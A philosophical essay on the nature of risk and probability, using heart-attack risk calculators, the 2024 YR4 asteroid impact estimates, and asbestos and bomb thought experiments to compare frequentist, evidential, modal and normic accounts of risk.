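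In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the other interpretations of probability face versions of the same problem as frequentism. If Joan's risk is a propensity, it belongs to some kind of set-up, and we have to say whether that is any woman with her measurements or her own body in every detail. If it is an evidential probability, it depends on which evidence we use, and a scan of her arteries may support a different figure than her doctor's notes do.

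Joan can avoid the problem by treating her risk as a credence, meaning her own degree of confidence that she will have a heart attack, but only under a theory too permissive to help her decide how confident to be. Such a theory allows her any degree of confidence, provided her beliefs fit together. If the theory also requires her confidence to match the known frequencies, she needs to know which frequencies to use. Hájek says that theories which avoid the problem are too uninformative to guide us.

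He concludes that the basic notion is the probability of one thing *given* another. "The probability that Joan has a heart attack" is therefore incomplete until we say what we are taking as given. On this view, the two calculators do not contradict each other merely by giving her different numbers, because their figures are conditional on different facts and based on different populations. Her doctor still has to choose what to take as given. It is probably sensible to include everything the doctor knows that bears on Joan's heart. The resulting figure is an evidential probability, which a new test result could change.

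### What a test can show

We can't tell which calculator was right about Joan by seeing whether she has a heart attack, because either outcome is compatible with both a 5.5% risk and an 8.0% risk.

We can test a risk figure much better on a group than on one patient. A calculator is *calibrated* if events happen as often as it predicts, so that about 7% of the people given a risk of 7% have a heart attack, and about 20% of those given 20%. Among 1,000 women like Joan, a risk of 8.0% means about 80 heart attacks and a risk of 5.5% means about 55. Chance would usually change either total by fewer than 20, so we could normally tell from a study of this size which figure was closer.

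According to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility*, the older equations overestimate today's risks by 40% to 80%. Whether PREVENT is more accurate depends on which patients we count. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compared both calculators' predictions with what happened to a large group of American patients. The older equations predicted too many heart attacks in the whole group. Among patients who did not take statins, however, PREVENT predicted too few, while the older equations were close except for the tenth of patients at highest risk.

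The likely reason is that statins prevent heart attacks, so a population in which many people take them has fewer. When Joan's doctor considers prescribing a statin, the relevant risk is her risk without it, and 8.0% may be the better estimate of that. The comparison is not as clean as an experiment, because people who never take statins may differ from the rest in other ways. A calculator can therefore be well calibrated for one question about Joan and badly calibrated for another.

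Even if we fix the question and the population, two perfectly calibrated calculators can disagree about one person. Imagine 1,000 women, 70 of whom will have a heart attack within ten years. Half of them have a certain marker in their blood, and half have a family history of heart disease. The heart attacks fall as follows:

| | Family history | No family history |
|---|---|---|
| **Marker** | 42 of 250 (16.8%) | 18 of 250 (7.2%) |
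| **No marker** | 8 of 250 (3.2%) | 2 of 250 (0.8%) |

A doctor who tells every woman her risk is 7% is perfectly calibrated. So is a doctor who asks only about family history and gives 10% to women who have it and 4% to the others, because 50 of the 500 women with a family history have heart attacks and 20 of the 500 without one do. A doctor who tests only for the marker gives 12% or 2% and is also calibrated. If Joan has the family history but not the marker, these three doctors put her risk at 7%, 10% and 2%. A colleague who uses both facts puts it at 3.2%. Each of the four doctors' figures matches the rate of heart attacks among the women who are given that figure.

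We still have a reason to prefer the colleague who uses both facts, because that colleague does better at *discrimination*, which means separating the people who will have heart attacks from those who won't. But an oracle who gave 100% to the 70 women who will have one and 0% to the other 930 would be perfectly calibrated and would discriminate best of all. Better prediction may therefore just move us towards knowing what will happen, rather than towards some true figure between 0 and 1 that belongs to Joan.

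Some disagreements between calculators can be tested. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* applied two calculators to the same patients and found that PREVENT gave the lower risk for 97% of them. The average gap was 6.35 percentage points. At most one calculator's average risk can match the rate of heart attacks in that group, so at least one calculator must be miscalibrated for it. In the imaginary example, by contrast, all the averages are 7%, and only the individual figures differ.

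### Is being at risk a harm?

Doctors want a risk figure because it helps them prevent heart attacks. Philosophers and lawyers have also asked whether being at risk is bad for a person even if the harm never happens. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* describes a woman called Beth, whose heart condition could kill her under enough stress. The stress never comes, and she never discovers the condition or feels any effect from it. Philosophers call this a *pure risk*, meaning that the harm never happens and the person never learns of the threat. The case is a useful test because Beth suffers no fear or injury, so any harm to her would have to come from the probability alone.

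The question matters to courts because negligence law normally compensates people only for damage. In the English case of *Barker v Corus* (2006), Lord Hoffmann treated the damage as the risk of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos can cause, rather than the cancer itself. *Risk and the damage requirement in negligence liability* (2015) argues that this is incoherent, because risk concerns what may happen, while a court that asks what caused a disease is examining what has already happened.

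The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argued in 1995 that risk is not a kind of harm. Handfield and Pisciotta set out his reasoning in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* Suppose that on our evidence an act has a 25% probability of injuring someone, but the objective probability, unknown to us, is zero. Perry thinks we would say that there seemed to be a risk but wasn't one, so a risk that exists only relative to our evidence can hardly have harmed anybody.

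Perry holds that if risk is objective, it is a frequency, and then the reference-class problem returns. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, points it at another person and pulls the trigger, and nothing happens. One in six trigger-pulls of this sort is fatal. But if determinism is true, this one also belongs to a narrower class of pulls with the cylinder in that position, and none of those is fatal. Perry sees "nothing magical" about whichever class we pick, which is generally the narrowest one for which we have figures. A discovery about revolvers could then change the size of the risk, and so change whether the victim had suffered a harm. That is hard to accept, because whether someone has suffered a harm should not depend on how much we know.

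In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) extends the criticism to regulators. He thinks their focus on risk in the frequency sense, which the US Supreme Court encouraged in a 1980 case about benzene, has no moral basis and should end.

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) reaches Perry's conclusion with a different argument. He takes a harm to be a setback to someone's legitimate interests, as his main opponents do, and asks how a mere probability could set anything back. In his first example, a woman aims a revolver at Adam, who hasn't noticed. She reasonably believes that one of its six chambers holds a bullet and the rest are empty, but the "bullet" is a blank. When she pulls the trigger, her credence that she will kill him is 1/6. Rowe objects that this credence exists only in her mind, where it cannot interfere with Adam's interests.

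Rowe illustrates objective risk with an imagined lottery machine that holds 20 balls and is wired to a gun pointed at Adam. The gun fires if ball 13 comes out, but a different ball does. Rowe asks when the risk harmed Adam, if it did. There was no risk before the machine started, and the matter was settled by the draw, so the only time left is while the balls were tumbling.

So Rowe adds a *perfect predictor*, who knows all the causes at work and can see that ball 13 will not come out. Someone who looks after Adam's interests and hears this prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. But if the risk itself were harming Adam, removing it would be worth some money. One could reply that real people never have such predictions. Rowe answers that the harm would then depend on our ignorance, which brings back the subjective kind of risk he has already rejected.

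Stefánsson accepts that these objections work, at least in a deterministic world, if risk is either someone's credence or a frequency. He proposes a different account, taken from the philosopher Richard Bradley, in which an objective probability is the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have if she were as well informed as possible about all the relevant facts. No such reasoner need exist, so the risk is not only in someone's mind. The facts determine it, much as they determine the temperature. A high temperature can make it unsafe for Beth to go running whether or not she has looked at a thermometer, and a risk of heart attack can likewise damage her interest in safety without her knowing.

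He replies that if someone really can predict with certainty that ball 13 will stay in the machine, then on the best possible judgement the probability of it coming out is zero. Adam then faces no objective risk, so the example cannot show that objective risks are harmless. If nobody can make such a prediction, Adam may well be at risk from the moment the machine starts, and his guardian has a reason to pay.

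This seems right as a reply to Rowe's example, but it depends heavily on what "possible" means. Stefánsson says his account works even if the world is deterministic. Yet if perfect prediction is possible in such a world, every objective risk is 0 or 1. Beth's condition, which never harmed her, would then have posed no risk to her, and there would be no pure risks left to be harmful. If perfect prediction is impossible, we need to know what prevents it. No doctor today can map every deposit in a living patient's arteries, but a future scanner might. Deciding whether the ideal reasoner has that scanner is much like deciding how narrow a group to put Joan in.

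*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) raises a problem for the view that risk is itself a harm, and the problem does not depend on any theory of probability. Suppose Ann has a 50% risk of an electric shock and Bob has a 25% risk of the same shock. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm, the risk counts as 50 units for Ann and 25 for Bob. If both get the shock, Ann has suffered 150 units and Bob 125, although their injuries are identical. Claire Finkelstein, who thinks that risk is a harm, replies that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each suffers 100. But then the shock makes Ann only 50 units worse off than she already was, and Bob 75, and it is strange that the same shock should do less damage to the person who was more likely to get it.

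Some risks may also harm people's interest in dignity. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that anyone who shoots at a person and misses has still harmed them in this way, by treating them as a target. This explains why attempted murder is much worse than a near miss from a falling branch. However, Rowe points out that the insult is the same when the gun holds a blank, so it does not come from the probability of injury. Placani's argument also does not cover Beth's heart condition, because nobody inflicted it on her.

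Putting people at risk can still be wrong, even if risk is not a harm. In *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, Maheshwari (2024) explains the wrong by what the person risked doing. On this view, it is wrong to risk killing someone because killing is wrong, even if nobody dies. Handfield and Pisciotta argue that people who impose risks can owe compensation for the wrong, whether or not they cause harm. They discuss a case in which medical researchers accidentally expose a patient, Jones, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits to see whether she gets the cancer and she does, no payment is likely to make up for it, but an earlier payment could compensate her for the risk.

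Handfield and Pisciotta judge whether someone has wrongly imposed a risk by the probability that a reasonable person in the same position would have arrived at, not the one that the person imposing the risk had in mind. The man with the revolver therefore cannot excuse himself by showing afterwards that the cylinder had stopped at an empty chamber. He could not have known that when he pulled the trigger, and on his evidence the probability of killing someone was one in six.

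## Asteroid 2024 YR4: a probability that rose to 3% and then collapsed

On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had passed Earth two days earlier at about twice the distance of the Moon. Almost at once, monitoring centres in the United States and Europe calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) gives their first estimate of the probability as about 0.05%. The asteroid turned out to be about 60 metres across. In 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people.

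The estimate passed 1% on 27 January 2025, which obliged the centres to alert governments and other space agencies. The European Space Agency (ESA) put it at 1.8% on 6 February. Then the full moon lit up the sky, and *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports no new observations for about a week. On 18 February NASA's figure reached 3.1%, the highest it had recorded for an object of this size or larger. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), new data cut it to 1.5% the next day, to 0.28% the day after, and soon to 0.004%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives a peak of 2.8% and a fall to 0.001% by 25 February.

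As the threat to Earth disappeared, the probability that the asteroid would hit the Moon on the same day rose from 0.8% on 19 February to 1.7% later that month. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in May, and NASA (2025) raised the figure to 4.3%. By then the asteroid was too faint for any ground-based telescope to see, and would remain so until 2028. Webb observed it twice more in February 2026. The latest probability of a lunar impact is zero, because NASA (2026) expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km above the Moon's surface.

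### Why the figure rose before it fell

Astronomers measure where an asteroid appears among the stars, work out which orbits fit the measurements, and run those orbits forward to the date in question. Over eight years, a tiny error in the estimated speed becomes a large error in the arrival time, so the possible positions form a long, thin strip.

Suppose the strip is simply a line 1,000,000 km long with Earth somewhere on it, and the asteroid is equally likely to be at any point along the line. Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so the probability of a collision is

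13,000 / 1,000,000 = 1.3%

Better data shorten the line to 420,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the probability becomes

13,000 / 420,000 ≈ 3.1%

The probability rises because astronomers have ruled out 580,000 km of possible positions, all of them misses, so the positions that mean a collision make up a larger share of those that remain. The asteroid has not swerved towards Earth. When more data shorten the line of possible positions again, Earth is no longer on it and the probability falls to 0.

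When ESA's experts announced a probability of 1.8%, they expected it to keep rising for a while and then fall. That expectation gave them no reason to raise the figure early, because no single rise was certain. Someone who has the 1,000,000 km line should think there is a 42% probability that Earth will still be on the line once it shrinks to 420,000 km, and a 58% probability that it won't. The average of the two results is 0.42 × 3.1% + 0.58 × 0 = 1.3%, which is the figure she has now. If a night's data remove only a tenth of the line, the probability of a small rise is 90% and the probability of a drop to zero is 10%. So we should usually see a long run of small rises followed by a collapse, even if nobody has made a mistake.

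On 4 February, Farnocchia simulated how the impact probability might change as more observations came in (*Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, 2025). He thought it would probably drop below 0.1% before the asteroid faded from view in April, but in the worst case it would exceed 20%.

The real calculations use a bell curve rather than an even spread. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the asteroid's predicted position along one axis measured from Earth. Before the 2026 observations, it was 269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, the asteroid would have to be between 257,870 and 260,500 km. A bell curve with that centre and spread has about 4.2% of its area in this range, close to the published probability of 4.3%.

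After the observations, the prediction was 280,610 km with a standard deviation of 720 km. The best estimate had moved by only half of the old standard deviation, so the asteroid was about where astronomers had thought it was. But the nearest position that would result in a lunar impact was now 28 standard deviations from the best estimate. NASA attributed the change to better precision, not to a shift in the asteroid's path.

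### Was there a risk in February 2025?

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was already on the orbit that will take it past Earth in 2032, and very little could happen on the way to change that. Apart from gravity, the main influence on its path is the Yarkovsky effect, a slight push that an asteroid gets because its sun-warmed surface gives off heat unevenly. De Wit and colleagues calculated that allowing for this push makes the asteroid's 2032 position only 5% more uncertain. If risk is physical chance, and that chance can depend on exactly where the asteroid was, then the risk on 18 February was zero or extremely close to it. On that view, the 3.1% estimate measured what astronomers didn't know, and Earth was exactly as safe that day as it is now. On the modal account, the risk depends instead on how different the asteroid's orbit would have had to be for it to hit Earth.

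However, nobody could have used the physical chance of zero on 18 February. That chance would have been close to 1 if the asteroid had been on course for Earth, and astronomers could not yet tell whether it was. They still had to decide whether to alert governments and whether the asteroid deserved scarce time on the largest telescopes. They could weigh the 3% figure against the cost of a telescope night or, if the figure had kept rising, the cost of a mission to deflect the asteroid. If the purpose of a risk figure is to guide such decisions, there was a real risk of about 3%, and better evidence removed it.

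I think the warnings are easier to understand in this second way. NASA did not retract the 3.1% as an error when the figure fell. It had been a good estimate of how likely a collision was, given the observations available at the time.

An earlier scare shows what an error would have looked like. On 11 March 1998, Brian Marsden announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass very close to Earth in 2028, and that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world. The next day, other astronomers found photographs of the asteroid from 1990, which increased the predicted miss distance to 980,000 km. The new evidence seemed to have ended a genuine risk.

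But Chodas and Yeomans (1998), in *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?*, analysed only the observations available on 11 March and got a probability of "essentially zero". The strip of possible positions was over a thousand times longer than it was wide, so nobody could say precisely how far away the asteroid would be. But the strip passed to one side of Earth, and the asteroid could hardly come closer than about 28,000 km. Marsden (1999), in *1997 XF11*, defended his announcement by arguing that astronomers needed more observations of the asteroid and that the publicity had quickly produced them. That may be a good reason for making an announcement, but it does not make a collision any more probable on the evidence he had.

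New data replaced both the 3.1% estimate and Marsden's "not entirely out of the question" within days, but only Marsden's statement was wrong when he made it. That error did not depend on how confident he was or how frightened newspaper readers were. Similarly, if NASA's analysts had misplaced a decimal point and published 31%, they would have been mistaken about the risk even if every astronomer had believed them.

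We can also check roughly whether such figures are calibrated, as with the heart-attack calculators. Farnocchia notes that an asteroid of this size hits Earth about once in 5,000 years. If the figures are calibrated, there should be about a hundred 1% warnings for each hit, or one every 50 years. If warnings came every few months, the calculated probabilities would be too high. The record is too short to show much. Only 2024 YR4 and the much larger Apophis, which peaked at 2.7% in 2004, have reached 1% in the last 25 years. Both missing is unsurprising, since two asteroids with impact probabilities near 3% would both miss about 94% of the time.

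### Keynes, Carnap and Williamson

The view that the evidence supported 3%, whatever anyone thought, dates back at least to *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), in which the economist John Maynard Keynes described probability as a logical relation between evidence and a hypothesis. The probability is 1 if the evidence entails the hypothesis, 0 if the evidence rules it out, and in between if the evidence partly supports it. Whether one statement entails another doesn't depend on whether anyone has noticed, and Keynes thought the same was true of partial support. He also believed that we can often just see how strong the support is, the claim that Ramsey rejected.

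Keynes also denied that every probability is a number. A high barometer is evidence against rain, and black clouds are evidence for it. When both occur together, he thought there might be no fact about whether rain is more likely than not.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to calculate the support instead of seeing it. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he imagined a list of every complete description of a very simple world. Each description gets a starting weight, and m(x) is the total weight of the descriptions in which x is true. The degree to which evidence e supports hypothesis h is then

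c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e)

We discard the descriptions that conflict with the evidence, then calculate what share of the remaining weight belongs to those in which the hypothesis is true. Astronomers do something similar when they discard the orbits that don't fit the observations.

The difficulty is choosing the weights. Giving every description the same weight seems fair, but it makes learning from experience impossible. Someone who had seen a hundred ravens, all black, would still give a probability of one half to the next one being black. Carnap preferred weights that let the past count, and by 1952 he had found a whole family of them. For a question with two possible answers, they give

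probability that the next case is a hit = (k + λ/2) / (n + λ)

where n is the number of cases so far, k is the number of hits among them, and λ sets how slowly we learn. Suppose all we know is that ten asteroids have reached the warning level and none of them hit. With λ = 2, the probability that the next one hits is 1/12, or about 8%. With λ = 20 it is 33%, and with λ = 0 it is zero. Carnap did not think that logic alone picked out the right λ, which is a serious gap in a theory that is supposed to make probability a matter of logic.

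Timothy Williamson's starting distribution avoids the gap by having no formula, though critics doubt whether such a distribution exists. The other half of his theory, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), is that a person's evidence is everything she knows and nothing else. If an astronomer wrongly believes that her telescope's clock was accurate, that belief is not part of her evidence, however sure of it she is. Evidential probability therefore depends less on psychology than it might seem. People can also be wrong about their own evidence, and so about what it supports, as Marsden seems to have been.

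### A lottery machine with the same 3%

On 18 February, the probability of a collision was 3%, the same as the probability of drawing a red ball from a lottery machine that holds 100 balls, three of them red. Engineers have weighed the balls and watched 100,000 draws, about 3% of which were red. Anyone offered a small bet on either the collision or a red ball should ask for the same odds.

The two probabilities differ in how much further evidence would change them. Another thousand draws, or a second weighing of the balls, would barely change the lottery's 3%, whereas one more night at a large telescope halved the asteroid's. Only the lottery's probability is *resilient*, in the sense used earlier for the caesium atom.

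The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave this idea a precise form in the 1970s. Choose a set of facts that one might learn, find the one that would move the probability furthest, and subtract the size of that move from 1:

resilience = 1 − max |P(A | E) − P(A)|

Here A is the event, and E stands for each of the chosen facts in turn. If the facts are past draws and the weights of the balls, the lottery's probability hardly changes, so its resilience is close to 1. If the facts are exact measurements of the asteroid's orbit, the probability of impact could rise from 0.03 to nearly 1, a change of about 0.97, so its resilience is only about 0.03.

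The result depends on which facts we choose. A film of the next draw would also replace the lottery's 3% with certainty, and exact knowledge of how the balls are moving might do the same, which is the old worry about whether chance can exist in a deterministic world. But no one can get such knowledge before the draw, whereas astronomers could observe the asteroid again. It therefore made sense to book telescopes for the asteroid, while it would not make sense to delay a decision about the lottery in the hope of a better figure.

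Keynes had a related notion, the *weight* of evidence, meaning how much relevant evidence there is, whichever way it points. More weight usually brings more resilience, but it didn't here. The 3.1% estimate was based on hundreds of observations, compared with a handful for December's 0.05%, yet it collapsed within days. An estimate can also last without being resilient. The 4.3% estimate for a Moon impact stood for about nine months only because the asteroid was so faint that nobody had looked.

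People who call the lottery's 3% "objective" and the asteroid's "subjective" are usually responding to this difference in resilience. But "objective" can mean either that a probability is correct whatever anyone thinks, or that it is a stable feature of a physical set-up, which further investigation would confirm. The asteroid's 3% could be objective only in the first sense, while the lottery's seems to be objective in both, which makes it look like a chance.

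### Whose evidence?

If risk is what the evidence supports, it depends on whose evidence we mean. On the night of 18 February, ESO's Very Large Telescope in Chile photographed the asteroid, and those observations helped halve the probability the next day. Anyone who had measured the new images before NASA updated its figure presumably had evidence for about 1.5%, while the rest of the world had evidence for 3.1%. Neither figure was a mistake, so on this view no single number was the risk that night.

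The 1998 case was more awkward because Marsden had a policy of keeping incoming observations to himself for a month, so nobody else could check his claim against the full data (Chapman, 1998, *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*). When he released them, other astronomers found within hours that the probability of a collision was essentially zero. By luck, the answer hardly depended on who had which data, because Chapman says the observations already public by late December 1997 ruled out a collision for all practical purposes. Otherwise, the risk calculated from the public data would have differed from the risk calculated from Marsden's.

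One could define the relevant evidence as everything astronomers have reported. This suits 2024 YR4, since dozens of observatories sent their measurements to the Minor Planet Center and the monitoring centres all used the same data. But the definition leaves out existing evidence that no one has examined. Astronomers ruled out a 2029 impact by Apophis after searching an archive and finding images of it from three months before its discovery. If such images count as evidence before anyone examines them, the earlier 2.7% impact probability was wrong from the start, but if they don't, astronomers could maintain a risk by not searching the archive.

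A defender of evidential probability can answer that we ask about risk for different purposes. To judge whether an alarm was reasonable, we should use the evidence that the people who raised it had. To judge whether they were careless, we should include what they could easily have found. I find this mostly convincing, but when the observer with the new images says "the risk isn't 3%", she seems to be correcting the official figure rather than reporting on a different body of evidence. We could side with her because she has more evidence, but someone with still more would have said zero. The defender therefore has to limit how much evidence counts. "What people could find out in time to act" is a sensible limit, but it is vague, like the limits on Stefánsson's ideal reasoner.

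### One set of observations, several numbers

Even if we agree on whose evidence counts, that evidence may not fix a single probability. Good observations should count for more than poor ones when calculating an orbit, but astronomers have to estimate how good each observation is. In *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting*, Vavilov, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the impact probability in four ways from the observations of 2024 YR4 up to 19 February 2025. They used either standard weights or new weights based on how much the observations scattered, and either kept every observation or dropped those that fitted the orbit badly.

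| | Standard weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Every observation** | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| **Poor fits dropped** | 2.8% | 0.01% |

The 0.01% estimate comes from dropping about a quarter of the observations and treating the rest as several times more accurate than usual. It would be unfair to prefer this estimate just because the asteroid will miss. A better test is how well each of the four orbits predicted the asteroid's observed positions over the following weeks, and the 0.01% orbit predicted them best. But the analysts could not run this test in February, and with the data up to 7 or 8 February, the same method had predicted later positions worse than the standard method. The new weights that gave 5.1% also predicted later positions better than the standard weights applied to the same observations. So the analysts could not have used even a good record of prediction to decide whether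 to announce 5% or 0.01%.

With very few observations, the starting assumptions matter more. An asteroid called 2008 TC3 hit Sudan about 20 hours after its discovery. In *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts*, Farnocchia, Chesley and Micheli (2015) calculated the probability of impact from its first four observations, which covered 43 minutes. Over so short a time, a small asteroid nearby is hard to distinguish from a larger one far away, so the calculation needs a prior, a probability distribution over distances and speeds before the data come in. Jeffreys' prior, a standard mathematical recipe, gave a 63% probability of impact. An even spread gave 4.4%, and a model of the known asteroid population gave 2.4%. They call the choice of prior "to some extent arbitrary".

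Three more observations raised all three figures to nearly 100%. Defenders of evidential probability often point to this sort of convergence, but it is little help to people who must decide before it happens. The defenders have a better reply in the case of Jeffreys' prior, which also gave a 17% probability of impact to a harmless object in the main asteroid belt. The even spread gave that object less than 0.01%, and Farnocchia and colleagues avoid Jeffreys' prior for that reason. So we can rule out some priors on good grounds, but more than one remains.

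Estimates of the same risk sometimes differ only because one uses less of the evidence. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (D'Abramo, 2010) suggests estimating the share of asteroids of a given size on the monitoring centres' risk lists that will ever hit Earth. For Apophis, this gives a probability of less than one in a million, compared with the centres' 1 in 38. But most listed asteroids never reach a probability near 1 in 38, and D'Abramo's figure leaves out the fact that Apophis did. This is the reference-class problem again, and here the narrower class, asteroids that have reached such a high probability, is clearly better.

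The remaining disagreements suggest that the evidence often supports a range of probabilities rather than a single number, as Keynes would have expected. Some analysts already report their results this way. In *Impact Probability Under Aleatory And Epistemic Uncertainties*, Tardioli, Farnocchia and colleagues (2020) did not know some of the physical properties that determine how sunlight pushes the asteroid Apophis, so they tried many distributions for them. They gave only an upper limit on the probability of an impact in 2036, which was 1 in 20,000 based on the data available in 2013.

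A range of 0.01% to 5% would have been inconvenient for 2024 YR4, because it includes the 1% at which the centres had to raise the alarm. To deal with this problem, NASA, ESA and an Italian centre, NEODyS, compared how they weighted and rejected data, according to Farnocchia's record of their meetings in January 2025. They accepted small differences but agreed that all three should cross 1% at the same time, and on 27 January they did. This was probably wise, since three conflicting alarms could have caused confusion. But the coordination makes the close agreement between 3.1% and 2.8% in February weaker evidence for a single correct figure than it seems. A careful reading of the evidence allowed answers other than 3.1%, although 50% would have been wrong, and so would a claim that the observations had already ruled out a collision.

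## Asbestos in a wall: does the risk depend on what is there?

Before astronomers could tell whether 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, its orbit had almost completely determined the answer. Asbestos in a wall is a simpler case, because it is either already there or not. Ebert and colleagues imagine someone about to drill into a wall of a West Australian house built in the 1970s, when builders commonly used asbestos. The person doesn't know whether the wall contains any. If it does, drilling may release fibres that can cause cancer decades later.

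*Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace 2024) adds a neighbour, here called Colin, to the example of the first driller, here called Ruth. Colin is about to drill into his own 1970s wall with the same evidence as Ruth, but only her wall contains asbestos. O'Sullivan and Mace think the risk is intuitively the same for both, since both ought to take exactly the same steps before drilling. Yet Ruth is about to breathe in asbestos and Colin plaster dust, so it isn't unreasonable to say that only she is at risk.

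### Three accounts of risk

Philosophers now mainly debate three accounts of risk. Each ranks claims, such as "this wall contains asbestos", by how risky they are, regardless of how bad the harm would be.

On the *probabilistic* account, a claim is riskier the more probable it is given the evidence. This is evidential probability, the kind that was about 3% for the asteroid. If what Ruth and Colin know about houses of that age makes asbestos 30% probable, the risk is 30% in both houses.

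Duncan Pritchard proposed the *modal* account of risk in 2015. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A possible world is closer to the actual world the less we would have to change to get there. One claim is riskier than another if it is true in a world closer than every world where the other is true. Ruth's wall contains asbestos in the actual world, and no world is closer than that, so her risk is as high as a risk can be. Colin's risk depends on the history of his house. It is high if his builder wanted asbestos sheets but the yard had just sold out, because very little would have to change for his wall to contain them. It is low if the builder always refused to use asbestos. In either case it is lower than Ruth's, and what the two of them know makes no difference.

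Ebert and colleagues developed the *normic* account, on which risk depends on how normal the harm would be, given the evidence. In their sense, an abnormal event is one that would need a special explanation, not merely a rare one. Newton (2022), in *Epistemic anxiety and epistemic risk*, gives the example of saying that Iain would normally be home by six. This partly means that if he isn't, something must explain it, such as a breakdown or heavy traffic. The risk that a claim is true depends on the most normal world in which it is true, and the more normal that world is, the higher the risk. Asbestos in an untested 1970s wall presumably needs no special explanation, so the normic risk is high for both neighbours. If both had certificates from a surveyor who had found none, asbestos would need explaining, perhaps by a careless survey, and the risk would be low for both.

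### Two bombs, and a third

Pritchard argues against the probabilistic account mainly by comparing two bombs. In each case, an evil scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it in time. Bomb 1 will explode only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw. There are 13,983,816 ways to draw six numbers from 49, so the odds against an explosion are about fourteen million to one. Bomb 2 will explode only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously chooses to speak a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds against all three happening are also fourteen million to one.

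He finds Bomb 1 clearly riskier because it would explode if a few coloured balls fell differently, whereas a great deal would have to change for Bomb 2 to explode. The normic account ranks the bombs the same way, but on the basis of how much explanation each explosion would need. Some six numbers have to come up, so the six that set off Bomb 1 would need no more explanation than any others. The monarch breaking into Polish, which would help set off Bomb 2, would need a good deal. On the probabilistic account, the bombs are equally risky.

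Ebert and colleagues add a third bomb, which works like Bomb 1 except that the numbers run from 1 to 99, so the odds are about 1.1 billion to one. Bomb 3 seems much less risky than Bomb 1, but its numbers could come up just as easily, and it would take just as little to explain why they did.

| | Ruth's wall and Colin's | Bomb 1 and Bomb 2 | Bomb 1 and Bomb 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probabilistic** | equal | equal | Bomb 1 riskier |
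| **Modal** | Ruth's riskier | Bomb 1 riskier | equal |
| **Normic** | equal | Bomb 1 riskier | equal |

Pritchard's pair works only if readers accept the stipulated odds, and they have reason not to. Ebert and colleagues asked a bookmaker for odds on Newport County being drawn against Manchester City in the FA Cup and then beating them by at least ten goals, and were quoted 5,000 to 1. If the three events that trigger Bomb 2 were independent and each had odds like that, the odds against it going off would be 5,000³, or 125 billion to one. Someone who feels safer with Bomb 2 may simply have noticed that it is less likely to go off.

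They also ran a survey to test whether other people share Pritchard's judgement. They recruited 106 native English speakers in the UK through a website and dropped one who had a background in philosophy. Respondents read about Bomb 1 and Bomb 2, each with stated odds of 1 in 14 million. They said which scenario they would prefer if the bomb might affect them, and whether the risk of detonation was higher in one scenario or equal in both.

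Fifty-five people said they would rather face Bomb 2, 17 chose Bomb 1, and 33 had no clear preference. Most, however, judged the bombs equally risky. The published test statistics imply that 61 gave this answer, 34 thought Bomb 1 riskier and 10 thought Bomb 2 riskier. Of the 55 who would rather face Bomb 2, 21 said the risks were the same.

People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to how they judge the risk. Psychologists have found that sports fans would rather bet on a match than on a chance event they consider equally likely, and a similar preference may draw people to the horse and the football teams. A survey can't show which account of risk is correct, and about a third of the sample did side with Pritchard. But the difference between the bombs is less clear than he thought, and it gives only weak support for abandoning probability.

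### If the asbestos is there, is the risk maximal?

Pritchard's ranking of the bombs also assumes that the horse, the football team and the Queen will behave as expected. If the three unlikely events that would set off Bomb 2 are in fact going to happen, it explodes in the actual world, and on the modal account its risk is as high as possible.

The same is true of every harm that is actually present or going to occur. Ebert and colleagues object that nobody could use this notion of risk to make decisions. Suppose two eyewitnesses have identified a defendant, and the jurors want to know the risk that he is innocent. If he is guilty, the modal risk is low, because a world in which he is innocent and both witnesses are wrong is very different from ours, but if he is innocent, the risk is maximal. The jurors therefore cannot assess the risk without taking a view on whether he is guilty, which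 is the question they are trying to decide.

Pritchard replied in 2022 that this confuses the actual risk with a reasonable assessment of it. Ruth can reasonably judge from the information she has that the risk is low. She will be wrong, but people can be reasonably wrong about any objective feature of the world. He also thinks that the modal account gives useful guidance to people who lack some of the facts. On this account, the managers of a nuclear power station should add a backup even if the safety system is unlikely to fail, so that more would have to go wrong before there was a disaster.

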